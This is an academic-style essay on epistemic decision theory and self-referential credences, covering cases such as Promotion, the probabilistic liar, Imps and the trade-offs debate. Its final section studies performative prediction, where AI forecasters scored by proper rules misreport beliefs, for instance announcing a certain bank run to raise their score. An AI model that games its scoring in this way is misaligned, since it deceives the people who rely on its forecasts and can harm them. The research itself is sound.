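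Evidential and causal accuracy theories give the same answer here, for the same reason that EDT and CDT agreed about denying X. A theory would have to use a graded form of the evidence-following rule to favour a high credence in Y. That rule scores every alternative by the agent's present credence in Y. The fixed-point requirement allows a credence of either 0 or 0.9, because both are fixed points, just as both answers to X were stable.

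An agent with excellent evidence for L can have a stable positive credence in Y only if Y correctly predicts how confident that evidence should make the agent. If c, the credence Y predicts, were 0.6, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in Y would have evidence that Y was 90% likely, so 0.6 would not be stable, and the only fixed point would be 0.

If c is 0, the results are very different.

| Credence in Y | Probability of Y given that credence | Expected score |
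|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | −0.000001 |

Any positive credence makes Y false, so smaller positive credences score better. But a credence of 0 leaves Y 90% likely and scores worse than any positive credence up to about 0.949. There is therefore no best credence, because the agent can improve any positive credence by halving it. There is also no fixed point, where the credence equals the chance it gives Y, since that chance is 0.9 when the credence is 0 and 0 when the credence is positive.

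This does the agent little harm in practice. If it can represent credences only to a certain number of decimal places, its smallest positive credence is the best one. Without that limit, it can get as close to a perfect score as it likes. By contrast, an agent answering "yes" or "no" to X′, the theory that predicts its own denial, could expect to be right at most 10% of the time. Still, it is strange that the agent in this case knows that Y is false but has to avoid being certain that it is false.

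In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter derives a contradiction from a related sentence, one provably equivalent to the claim that the *rational* credence in it is 0. The argument starts from the weak principle that it is never rational to give any credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". When A is this sentence, the two halves are equivalent, so the rational credence in A is 0. But A is equivalent to that claim, so A has now been proved, and it is not rational to have a credence of 0 in something one has proved.

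One response Schechter considers is that the sentence has no rational credence. The case of Y gives this response some motivation, because it shows how a claim could lack a best credence. But if the sentence has no rational credence, then its rational credence is not 0, so the sentence seems to be false. It is then hard to explain why a credence of 0 would not be rational.

Y with c = 0 doesn't lead to this contradiction, because Y is about the agent's actual credence and is either true or false whatever that credence is.

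### A claim that is true only if the agent doubts it

The agent can approach a perfect score for Y because there is only one exact credence to avoid. Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) discusses a claim whose truth depends on a whole range of credences. The claim is true if the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, and false otherwise. Campbell-Moore calls it π in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016). Philosophers often call such sentences *probabilistic liars*, after the liar sentence "This sentence is not true".

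Campbell-Moore adapts Promotion to show that π need not be a trick of language. In this version, Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is not 1/2 or more. Whatever her credence is, she will either be promoted or not, so the claim that she will be has an ordinary truth value.

If the agent's credence in π is below 1/2, π is true and the score is worse than −0.25. If it is 1/2 or more, π is false and the best possible score is −0.25, which the agent gets at exactly 1/2. The most accurate credence in π is therefore 1/2, and π is false at that credence.

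So far this resembles Promotion, but it differs once Caie also considers the agent's credence in not-π. If the agent's credence in π is 1/2, not-π is certainly true, so the most accurate credence in not-π is 1. The total score in the table is the sum of the quadratic scores for the two credences.

| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | Is π true? | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | −2 |
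| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | No | −2 |

The most accurate credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1.5. The probability axioms require them to add up to 1, so they are *incoherent*. The best coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which has twice the penalty.

This conflicts with James Joyce's well-known argument for coherence, which holds that incoherent credences are irrational because some alternative is more accurate whatever the world is like. For the pair (0.5, 1), one such alternative is (0.25, 0.75). If π is true, the first pair scores −1.25 and the second −1.125. If π is false, they score −0.25 and −0.125. But an agent with the second pair would have a credence in π below 1/2, so π would be true and the agent would score −1.125, whereas an agent with the first pair would score −0.25. Caie thinks that only this comparison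 matters, and that a set of credences should be assessed in the world that would be actual if the agent had them.

Caie's other argument for incoherence concerns *introspection*, the ability to recognise one's own credences. Suppose an agent has coherent credences and is more than 50% confident of the truth about whether its credence in π is at least 1/2.

- If its credence in π is at least 1/2, it is more than 50% confident of that fact. But that fact is equivalent to not-π, so by coherence its credence in π is below 1/2.
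- If its credence in π is below 1/2, it is more than 50% confident of that fact. But that fact is equivalent to π, so its credence in π is above 1/2.

Each possibility rules itself out, so an agent that recognises these equivalences can't be both coherent and introspective about π. The pair (0.5, 1) avoids this problem, because the agent is certain of not-π and therefore certain that its credence in π is at least 1/2.

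Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, instead give up introspection, the rule that an agent certain of a claim is also certain of its own certainty. Their axioms keep credences coherent and allow sentences about credences, including a liar sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is not 1. They prove that adding introspection makes these axioms inconsistent, but adding the converse rule does not. The result applies only if the agent must also be certain of the introspection rule, so it leaves open whether some agents could satisfy the rule without being certain of it.

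Their liar is the mirror image of Y with c = 0. It is false if you are certain of it and true otherwise, so a credence of 0.999 scores almost perfectly, but there is no best credence.

### Credences that accuracy should not require

Campbell-Moore argues that Caie's way of assessing credences has consequences much worse than incoherence.

One of them undermines Caie's appeal to introspection. Suppose a claim is true exactly if the agent's credence in it is *at most* 1/2. The most accurate credence is again 1/2, but now the claim is true at that credence. The agent's credence is then at most 1/2, yet the agent must be only 50% confident that it is. Giving up coherence therefore doesn't save introspection if the agent must also maximise accuracy in Caie's sense.

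Equivalent sentences can also require different credences. "π or 0 = 1" is true exactly when π is. The most accurate credence in π is 1/2. Having that credence makes both sentences false, so the most accurate credence in "π or 0 = 1" is 0. Campbell-Moore credits this example to Benja Fallenstein.

The score does not even keep credences between 0 and 1. Suppose a claim is true exactly if the agent's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. A credence of −1/4 would make the claim false and miss the truth by only 1/4, while any credence between 0 and 1 would miss by at least 1/2. One could forbid negative credences, but Campbell-Moore points out that considerations of accuracy would not justify the ban.

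The best credences can also depend on the measure of accuracy. For example, a claim might be true exactly if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while the agent's credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The claim is then true if the agent's credences in the claim and its negation are 0.5 and 0, and also if they are 0.6 and 0.2. The first pair has the more accurate credence in the negation and the second has the more accurate credence in the claim, so the better pair depends on how the measure weighs the two errors.

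| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Total quadratic penalty | Total absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

The second pair is more accurate by the quadratic score, and the first is more accurate by absolute distance. Absolute distance isn't proper, but Campbell-Moore shows that similar examples exist for most pairs of measures, including proper ones. Absolute distance also corresponds to one way of measuring an agent's guaranteed losses from betting on its credences. So the agent can't always both maximise its accuracy by the quadratic score and minimise its guaranteed betting losses.

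These results count heavily against treating Caie's criterion as a definition of rational credence, because credences that differ between sentences the agent knows to be equivalent hardly represent how the agent takes the world to be. The results count less against using the criterion to advise an agent that cares only about its score, since such an agent has no reason to mind incoherent credences if they score best.

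### Adopting a credence and having one

Campbell-Moore therefore rejects Caie's criterion, following Jason Konek, Ben Levinstein and Jennifer Carr in distinguishing the accuracy of *coming to have* certain credences from the accuracy of those credences as judged from the agent's present state. Konek and Levinstein argue that only the second matters, because credences are supposed to fit the world, and an agent shouldn't try to make the world fit its credences.

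There is more than one way to judge credences from a present state. Campbell-Moore considers an agent whose credences are 1/3 in π and 2/3 in not-π.

| What the agent maximises | Best credence in π | Best credence in not-π |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the world that would result from the new credences | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected accuracy, weighted by present credences | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Accuracy in the world as it is, given present credences | 1 | 0 |

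The first row is Caie's criterion. The second is the usual criterion, by which any coherent agent approves of its own credences if the scoring rule is proper. Campbell-Moore thinks the usual criterion is too permissive. For example, suppose Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent, so they meet the criterion, even though she is wrong about her credence in heads, which is 0.

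Campbell-Moore prefers the third row for an agent that knows its own credences. With a credence of 1/3 in π, the agent can tell that π is true, so certainty of π looks most accurate. But becoming certain of π would make π false, and the agent's new credences would have the worst possible score, −2. Certainty of not-π would then look most accurate, but adopting it would make π true again. Whatever precise credences the agent has, it would judge some other credences to be more accurate.

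This reply has a serious drawback for a truth-directed agent. Konek and Levinstein's distinction explains why Bob, in the modified version of Leap, should not become certain that he will succeed just to make his success more predictable. It does not help in the same way with π, where an agent following the third criterion alternates between the two worst results in the table. The pair (0.5, 1) may not be a rational state of belief, but one would recommend it to an agent that wanted the best score.

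### Suspending judgment about the probabilistic liar

The cycle depends on the agent having exact access to its own credence. Reaber concludes that cases where no attitude is rational arise only for highly idealised agents. If the outcome depended on a slightly inexact reading of the agent's credence, the chance of π could fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as the credence rose past 1/2, and there would be a fixed point in between.

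*Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, gives a related example: a sentence that is true exactly if the method's own future probability for it is below 0.5. Conditional on that future probability being exactly 0.5, the method's present probability for the sentence is very low, since the sentence would then be false. Conditional only on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5, the present probability is roughly 0.5, because this information doesn't settle whether the future probability will be below 0.5.

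Another option is to drop the assumption that an agent has a single credence in every claim. On an *imprecise* model, a set of probability functions represents the agent's state, and the agent need not favour any one of them. This could stop the cycle if, for example, the set contains just the credences 0 and 1 in π. A credence of 0 makes π true and so leads to 1, and a credence of 1 makes π false and so leads to 0, so the set stays the same even though each member changes. Campbell-Moore calls such a state a *stable state*. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, had already proposed a theory on which some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities.

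Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar, π. Bowen treats suspending judgment as a definite attitude, represented by imprecise credences. It therefore differs from having no attitude at all and from having a credence of 1/2, which would make π false. Bowen sees this as a principled way to relax the demand for coherence, since the agent doesn't have to settle on incoherent credences like 0.5 and 1.

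Whether suspending judgment helps depends on what it does to π. Suppose an agent with imprecise credences doesn't count as having a credence of 1/2 or more. Then Alice's boss, whose rule is to promote her if she doesn't have such a credence, will do so if she suspends judgment. She can work this out, so she has no obvious reason to go on suspending judgment. She is in much the same position as someone who suspends judgment about the contrary demon's coin and can see that it will land heads.

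Bowen accepts that this account faces a new paradox, a *revenge* problem, that can be stated in terms of suspended judgment itself. It arises, for example, with a claim that is true exactly if the agent either suspends judgment about it or has a credence in it below 1/2. Suspending judgment makes the claim true, so the evidence supports believing it, but believing it makes it false. Bowen responds that a rational agent can have an *indeterminate* attitude to such claims, so that there is no fact of the matter about which attitude it has.

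Before arguing for incoherence, Caie took a similar approach in *Paradox and Belief* (2011). On that view, anyone who gives up classical logic to deal with the liar sentence should also give it up for claims about what a rational agent believes. If the liar is neither definitely true nor definitely untrue, it should also be unsettled whether the agent believes it. This preserves the principles of coherence and introspection that π seemed to make incompatible.

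The proposal is more plausible for a self-referential sentence than for Alice's promotion. If it is indeterminate whether Alice's credence is at least 1/2, and her boss follows the rule exactly, then it seems to be indeterminate whether she is promoted, even though she will be able to find out from her next payslip.

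## Giving up one true belief to gain others

In Promotion and Leap, the agent's credence in a claim affects only whether that claim is true. Greaves also describes Imps, a case in which the agent's credence in one claim affects whether many others are true. The agent can then accept a large error about one claim in return for greater accuracy about the others.

Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. A nearby summerhouse holds n more children (ten in Greaves's version), who can read her mind. If Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the others has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child there, they will all come out. Emily must settle on a credence that there is a child in front of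 her and a credence that each of the others will come out.

### The price of the trade

Suppose Emily matches her credence about each summerhouse child to that child's chance of coming out. Her expected quadratic score, added up over all n + 1 claims, is

−(1 − x)² − n(x/2)(1 − x/2).

- If x = 1, she is exactly right about the child on the grass and has a credence of 1/2 in each of the other claims. Each of those scores −1/4 however it turns out, so her total is −n/4.
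- If x = 0, she is as wrong as she could be about the child on the grass, which costs her 1, and exactly right about the others. Her total is −1.

Giving up the belief therefore raises Emily's total score when n is above 4. No intermediate value of x does better, because the total equals −1 − (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²), and 2x − x² rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x does. With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily scores −2.5 if she believes what she sees (x = 1), −2.125 if x is 1/2, and −1 if she denies what she sees (x = 0). The threshold of 4 depends on the quadratic score, but Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that one can construct a case of this kind for any measure of accuracy.

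Greaves's Embezzlement case seems to involve the same trade. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting what she will believe. If he predicted that she would think him guilty, he scrambled some files so that each statement in them is as likely to be false as true. If he predicted that she would think him innocent, he left the files alone, and every statement in them is true. Charlie has read n of these statements.

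Under an accuracy theory based on EDT, the figures are nearly the same as Emily's. Believing that the colleague is guilty is evidence that he scrambled the files, so it has an expected score of about −n/4. Believing that he is innocent has an expected score of about −1. If n is above 4, Charlie should therefore believe that he is innocent. A theory based on CDT avoids this result because the colleague has already either scrambled the files or left them alone. Changing her credence would lower Charlie's score by 1 and would not make any of the statements more likely to be true, so she should keep believing that he is guilty and be about 50% confident of each statement.

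The causal theory can't treat Emily's case the same way, because her credence does affect what the children do. Like the evidential theory, it implies that she should become certain that there is no child in front of her.

Greaves describes being torn about Imps. Emily has conclusive evidence that the child is there, but if she ignored it, she could make almost all her beliefs in the case accurate. Greaves finds that no accuracy-based decision theory fits intuitions about what is rational in such cases, and takes this to support the view that the ordinary notion of rational belief is not about producing accurate beliefs. Greaves does not settle whether to give up the decision theory or the ordinary notion.

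### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein think that one of the conflicting intuitions is about the credences Emily has and the other is about the act of adopting them.

They explain the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he wouldn't fix it by changing the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list, because an action is good to the extent that it makes the world match them. Beliefs are like the record, because they are good to the extent that they match the world. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief may also have effects, and may even make itself true, but that isn't what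 makes it a good belief.

This gives one formula for acts and another for states of belief. Let s(q, w) be the accuracy of a set of credences q in a world w, and let P_q be the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it adopts q.

- The value of adopting q is Σ P_q(w) × s(q, w)
- The value of q as a state is Σ P(w) × s(q, w)

The first formula is CDT for an agent that wants only accuracy. The second has the same form as Savage's, but its probabilities must reflect everything the agent knows. Konek and Levinstein assume that the agent knows its own credences and how they affect the chances. If its credence in a claim differs from the chance it knows the claim to have, it should use the chance to estimate accuracy. On their account, an agent is irrational if it ought to estimate that some other set of credences is more accurate than its own.

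Suppose Emily has taken the trade. She knows that there is a child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, so she should regard certainty of all eleven claims, which would score 0, as more accurate than her own credences, which score −1. She is therefore irrational, even though adopting those certainties would leave each of the ten children with only a 50% chance of coming out and lower her expected score to −5. Emily has no reason to prefer different credences only if she is certain that there is a child in front of her.

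In Promotion, if Alice's credence that she will be promoted is x, she knows that the chance is 1 − x and should estimate that a credence of 1 − x would be more accurate. She is therefore irrational unless x is 1/2. In Leap, Bob's credence always equals his chance of success, so he has no reason to prefer a different one.

| Case | Best credence to adopt for accuracy | Credences that count as rational |
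|---|---|---|
| Imps, with ten children | 0 that there is a child in front of her | 1 |
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |

When only one claim is involved, the test amounts to Reaber's requirement that a rational credence be a fixed point, so it leaves an agent with no rational credence if there is no fixed point. This happens when Alice's boss will promote her exactly if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. Konek and Levinstein accept this, and compare Alice to Betsy, who can press either of two buttons that pay money into her bank account. A sensor detects her preferences and makes whichever button she prefers pay less. If she is indifferent, one of them still pays more. Betsy can't have rational preferences about the buttons either, and Konek and Levinstein blame her situation for this, not the theory.

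Their test depends on the agent having accurate beliefs about the chances. They acknowledge that an agent might become more accurate overall by adopting inaccurate credences about the chances, and that their principle about using chances would then give the wrong result.

Konek and Levinstein do not deny that Emily should take the trade if she can and if accuracy is all she wants. They regard this as a practical judgment, because many kinds of acts affect how accurate someone's beliefs are, such as building the Large Hadron Collider or perhaps reading a sister's diary. Someone who leaves the diary closed may end up with less accurate beliefs, but nobody would call that a failure to believe rationally. They regard adopting a credence because of its effects as a practical matter too.

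### Accuracy and learning from evidence

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, also wants to avoid trades like Emily's, but argues that the aim of having accurate beliefs can't explain why one should refuse them. Carr's example has the same structure as Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. Before hearing this, the student had a credence of 0.5 that she would succeed, conditional on the teacher's claim being true.

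*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for learning from evidence. When an agent learns E, its new credence in a claim should equal its old credence in that claim given E. The student should therefore have a credence of 0.5. But as in Leap, evidential and causal accuracy theories both require her to become certain of success or certain of failure, so both conflict with conditionalization.

This is surprising, because Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that conditionalization always maximises expected accuracy. Carr explains that their argument uses a different quantity, the one in Konek and Levinstein's formula for states. This formula averages the score of a credence over all the worlds the agent thinks possible, including worlds where the agent has some other credence.

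| New credence in success | Expected score if the student adopts it | Value by the formula for states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The student knows that a credence of 1 would be perfectly accurate if she had it, but the formula gives it a value of −0.5. If an agent knows the value of something for certain, its expected value should be the same. Carr concludes that the formula measures how close a set of numbers is to the truth in various worlds, whether or not anyone there has the credences the numbers describe. It therefore does not measure the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs.

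The same thing happens with beliefs about one's own credences. Suppose an agent thinks it 50% likely that it will have a particular credence tomorrow. It considers two plans, both of which would give it that credence. Under the first plan it would be certain that it has the credence, and under the second it would be 50% confident. The first plan guarantees a true belief, but the formula gives it a lower value, −0.5, than the second plan's −0.25.

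Carr nevertheless thinks that conditionalization is right about the handstand. The student might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that she is the sort of person who will be unsure. What the teacher told her favours neither success nor failure. It would be strange if the same evidence supported complete certainty of success and complete certainty of failure but nothing in between. Carr concludes that rational belief does not consist in pursuing accuracy, and that rules like the formula for states need some other justification.

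Perhaps the student should aim to match the chances instead of the truth. Every credence in success, including 0.5, would then do equally well. Carr replies with a claim whose chance differs from the agent's credence in it by 0.5, unless that credence is 0.79, in which case the chance is also 0.79. Only a credence of 0.79 matches the chance, but this hardly shows that the evidence supports the claim to that degree. The example also counts against Konek and Levinstein's test, which only 0.79 passes.

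Konek and Levinstein also reply to the broader complaint that their theory no longer treats rational belief as a means to accuracy. They compare two ways to make a birthday present match what one's partner wants. One is to find out what the partner wants and buy it. The other is to buy socks and give the partner a pill that makes them want socks. The pill is probably more reliable, but it is a terrible way to choose a present. Similarly, Konek and Levinstein think norms of rational belief are means to the right kind of accuracy, which comes from fitting one's credences to the world.

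The comparison is persuasive, but accepting it means accepting much of what Carr claims. The pill produces a perfect match, so something other than the match must be wrong with it. If Emily's trade is like the pill, then something other than accuracy must also matter to rational belief. This could plausibly be direction of fit, but an agent that cared only about how accurate its beliefs turned out to be would have no reason to care about direction of fit.

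Their test also doesn't require conditionalization. If the student ignores her earlier credences and becomes certain that she will succeed, her credence matches the chance and passes the test. Carr makes a related objection to James Joyce, who proposed that one could approve of adopting some credences while criticising the state that results. This is plausible when the resulting credences are incoherent, but in the handstand case they are coherent. The only thing wrong with the student's certainty is how she arrived at it, so one can't criticise the certainty while approving of how she arrived at it.

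*Against the Truth Norm* suggests another way to keep a connection between rational belief and truth. Suppose it is raining and an agent doesn't believe that it is. A complete description of the world would include both facts, but if the agent believed both, one of its beliefs would be false. So one can rank possible states of belief by how well they describe the world, without concluding that an agent ought to have the highest-ranked one. Similarly, the eleven certainties that Emily should prefer after taking the trade describe her situation perfectly only as long as she doesn't have them.

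### The objection to trading beliefs off

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, thinks the mistake is to explain what people should believe by what it would be good for them to believe. He compares this to ethical theories that judge actions by how much good they do. Such theories can permit harming one person to benefit several others, and critics object that this ignores the separateness of persons. A theory that judges beliefs by how well they promote true belief can likewise permit believing a claim against the evidence to gain true beliefs about other things.

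In one of Berker's examples, an atheist scientist can get a research grant from a religious organisation only by sincerely coming to believe in God. The grant would lead to many true beliefs about other matters. That might be a reason to try to believe in God, but it doesn't make the belief any more reasonable. Berker argues that even defenders of value-first theories reject some trades of this sort, and that the methods philosophers have used to try to rule out such trades in ethics don't work for belief.

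*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* mentions the possible defence that people ought to believe what fits their evidence *because* this gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. This is a good explanation in ordinary cases, but it gives Emily no reason to respect her evidence, since she knows that doing so will leave her less accurate overall.

Konek and Levinstein's theory rules out the trade. They assess Emily's credence only by how well it fits the world, so what the children do because of it can't count in its favour. They present this as a way to keep the value-first approach. But Berker defines the approach by the idea that whatever is valuable is something to bring about. Konek and Levinstein think accurate beliefs are valuable but that rationality does not require an agent to bring them about by changing the world. So their theory may avoid Berker's objection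 by giving up the idea he objects to.

### From beliefs to answers

Suppose the children now listen to what Emily says instead of reading her mind. She must answer eleven yes-or-no questions: whether there is a child in front of her and, for each of the ten others, whether that child will come out. If she says "yes" to the first question, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she says "no", all ten will come out. As before, each true answer is worth 1.

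- Saying "yes" to the first question is worth 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6
- Saying "no" to the first question is worth 0 + 10 × 1 = 10

With n children, the true answer has a value of 1 + n/2 and the false answer has a value of n, so the false answer is better when n is above 2. Konek and Levinstein's defence of believing what one sees doesn't count against giving the false answer. They judge acts by their effects, even when the agent wants only accuracy, and giving an answer is an act. When Emily was choosing credences, she couldn't both perform the best act and be in the best state, because the act would have put her in a different state. Here she can say "no" while remaining certain that the child is there.

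Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, draw a similar distinction between advice and criticism. Decision theory advises agents on the basis of whatever they value, and would even advise a serial killer to kill, while ethics can criticise the killer's values. Blackwell and Drucker think epistemic decision theory differs in the same way from epistemology, the study of what people ought to believe. If so, "Say no" can be good advice for Emily without implying anything about what she should believe.

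Saying "no" is good advice only if she wants as many true answers as possible. If she wants *all* her answers to be true, she should say "yes", because a "no" rules that out and a "yes" leaves a 1 in 1,024 chance of it. When there are several questions, an agent who cares only about truth could have either aim.

This ambiguity doesn't arise when an agent has to answer only whether X is true, where X is the theory that predicts the agent will affirm X. A denial of X is itself sure to be true, whereas Emily's "no" is a falsehood she tells to make her other answers true. Berker's objection to trade-offs therefore doesn't apply to denying X.

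Direction of fit matters more, because it can lead to a different verdict on believing X than on affirming it. In the running example, an agent that has not yet answered has a credence of 0.855 in X. If it adopted a credence of 0 while still 95% confident that it would affirm X, it would fail Konek and Levinstein's test, since a credence of 0 has an expected score of −0.855, compared with about −0.124 for a credence of 0.855. But denying X is an act, and it is worth 1, compared with 0.9 for affirming X. The agent can therefore think that X is probably true until it starts to settle on denying it. Its credence in X then falls to 0 because it has learned something about its own answer.

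An agent can pass the test with a credence of 0 in every such theory. If Y entails that the agent's credence in Y is 0.9, credences of 0 and 0.9 both pass, because both are fixed points. Konek and Levinstein say that their test works the same way whether or not a claim's dependence on the agent's credences is causal.

Someone who thinks the agent should affirm X could object that an answer is an act that also represents the world, correctly or incorrectly. In Anscombe's example, the detective's mistake is in a written record, not a belief. Konek and Levinstein point out that the act of adopting a credence does not itself represent anything, which is one reason they do not assess it directly for accuracy. That reason doesn't apply to answers, so perhaps we should assess an answer as they assess a belief, by how well it fits the world.

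This would still not favour affirming X. Once the agent knows how it has answered, either answer to X is acceptable, just as both were stable under the evidence-following rule. Neither answer is acceptable for X′, the theory that predicts its own denial. To show that *only* affirming X is acceptable, one would have to judge a denial by how likely X seemed before the agent denied it. But under Konek and Levinstein's test, an agent must use everything it knows about its own state, including the fact that it has denied X.

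## Forecasters scored on accuracy whose forecasts change the outcome

Promotion and Leap concern private credences, but published forecasts raise the same problem. People react to a published forecast, and their reactions can change how likely the event is. A pessimistic forecast for a bank, for example, can lead depositors to withdraw their money. Suppose that a forecaster, human or AI, cares only about its score under a proper scoring rule, and that publishing a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p).

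Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be accurate.

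### Honest forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes. Once the forecaster has published p, it believes the event has probability f(p), so the forecast is honest only if p is a fixed point, where p = f(p).

If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, the fixed point is p = 0.375. The expected quadratic score is again −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)), which simplifies to −0.3 + 0.4p − 0.6p² and is highest at p = 1/3.

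| Forecast | Resulting probability | Penalty for the gap | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.0196 | 0.2244 | −0.2440 |
| 1/3 | 0.367 | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | −0.2333 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.2344 | −0.2344 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | −0.2500 |

Moving from 0.375 to 1/3 adds 0.0011 to the forecaster's penalty for the gap but removes 0.0022 by making the event more predictable. Close to a fixed point, the penalty for the gap grows with the square of the move, while the penalty for unpredictability falls roughly in proportion to the move, so a small move in the right direction lowers the total. The exceptions are a fixed point of exactly 1/2 and one where a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves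 that such exceptions are rare. If f is smooth and drawn at random from a wide class of distributions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is a best-scoring forecast.

The dishonesty in this example is slight, but it grows when people react more strongly to the forecast. With f(p) = 0.075 + 0.8p, the fixed point is still 0.375, but the best-scoring forecast is 0. The event then has a probability of 0.075, so the forecaster has misreported its belief and made the event much less likely than it would be at the fixed point.

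The change need not be a welcome one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points, where the announced probability equals the probability that results from announcing it, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic score, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected score of −0.09. But announcing that a run is certain makes one 94.6% likely and has an expected score of −0.054, the highest of any forecast. A forecaster that cares only about its score would therefore announce that a run is certain and help to cause it.

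### Changing the scoring rule

Other proper scoring rules might do better than the quadratic score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown, in a two-outcome model, that proper rules can reward manipulation, and it proposed a class of rules that avoids this.

To see what a different rule can achieve, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. If everything is smooth, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

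p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p),

where f′(p) is how fast the event's probability responds to the forecast. For the quadratic score, G(p) is −p(1 − p) and G′(p)/G″(p) is p − 1/2. In the first example the gap is 0.2 × (1/3 − 1/2), or about −0.033, which is the difference between 1/3 and 0.367.

The gap is small if G′/G″ is small everywhere. With two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues achieve this with exponential rules, for which G(p) is e^(kp) and the ratio is 1/k. The rule's designer needs to know only a limit on the slope of f, not f itself. If the slope is never more than 1, setting k to 100 keeps the forecast within 0.01 of the resulting probability. If the limit is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and a suitable rule can also bring the forecast arbitrarily close to it.

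The drawback is that the rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. With k = 100, the penalty for a small misreport is about 17 million times as large when the probability is near 2/3 as when it is near 1/2. An AI trained this way might learn little about events with probability near 1/2, and nobody would pay a human forecaster on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule is more practical if people react only weakly to the forecast. For slopes up to 0.2, k = 20 gives the same accuracy, and the ratio is about 28.

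With three outcomes, uneven stakes are not enough to prevent errors. The forecaster can shift its forecast along a line on which G is constant, while people's reactions push the actual probabilities in a direction that increases G. For any proper rule, there is some f within the limit on slopes for which this shift raises the forecaster's expected score. When the limit is small, the error that no rule can prevent grows at least in proportion to it.

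Oesterheld and colleagues also estimated typical errors under the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear functions f for five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The forecast's average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. Large errors therefore don't require a contrived f, but these results are weak evidence about real forecasts because the functions weren't chosen to resemble how people react to news.

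### Treating the outcome as given

Another approach is to keep the scoring rule and change what the forecaster optimises. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast has a higher expected score when the outcome probability is held at the value the original forecast produces. Under a strictly proper rule, only a forecast that matches the probability gets the best expected score, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the first example, a forecast of 1/3 produces a probability of 0.367. A forecaster that treated each new probability as fixed would move to 0.367, then 0.373, and converge to 0.375.

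CDT does not recommend this here. As in Promotion and Leap, CDT and EDT agree that a forecaster that wants a high score should publish 1/3. Oesterheld and colleagues link stability to CDT only for a forecaster that treats its forecast as evidence about the outcome but not as a cause of it. Stability is closer to Konek and Levinstein's test, which requires a credence to fit the chance it produces.

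For an AI forecaster, the training method can matter as much as the scoring rule. Ordinary training adjusts the forecast to score better on the outcome that occurred, ignoring the forecast's effect on that outcome. Under suitable assumptions, this leads to fixed points. Methods that try many forecasts and keep the highest-scoring ones instead lead to the forecast that scores best once its effect on the outcome is included. The same can happen if developers use ordinary training but select among learning algorithms by their total score.

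Stability makes the forecast honest but doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster that repeatedly updates to the probability resulting from its last forecast will settle at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above, so whether the bank is likely to survive may depend on an arbitrary first guess.

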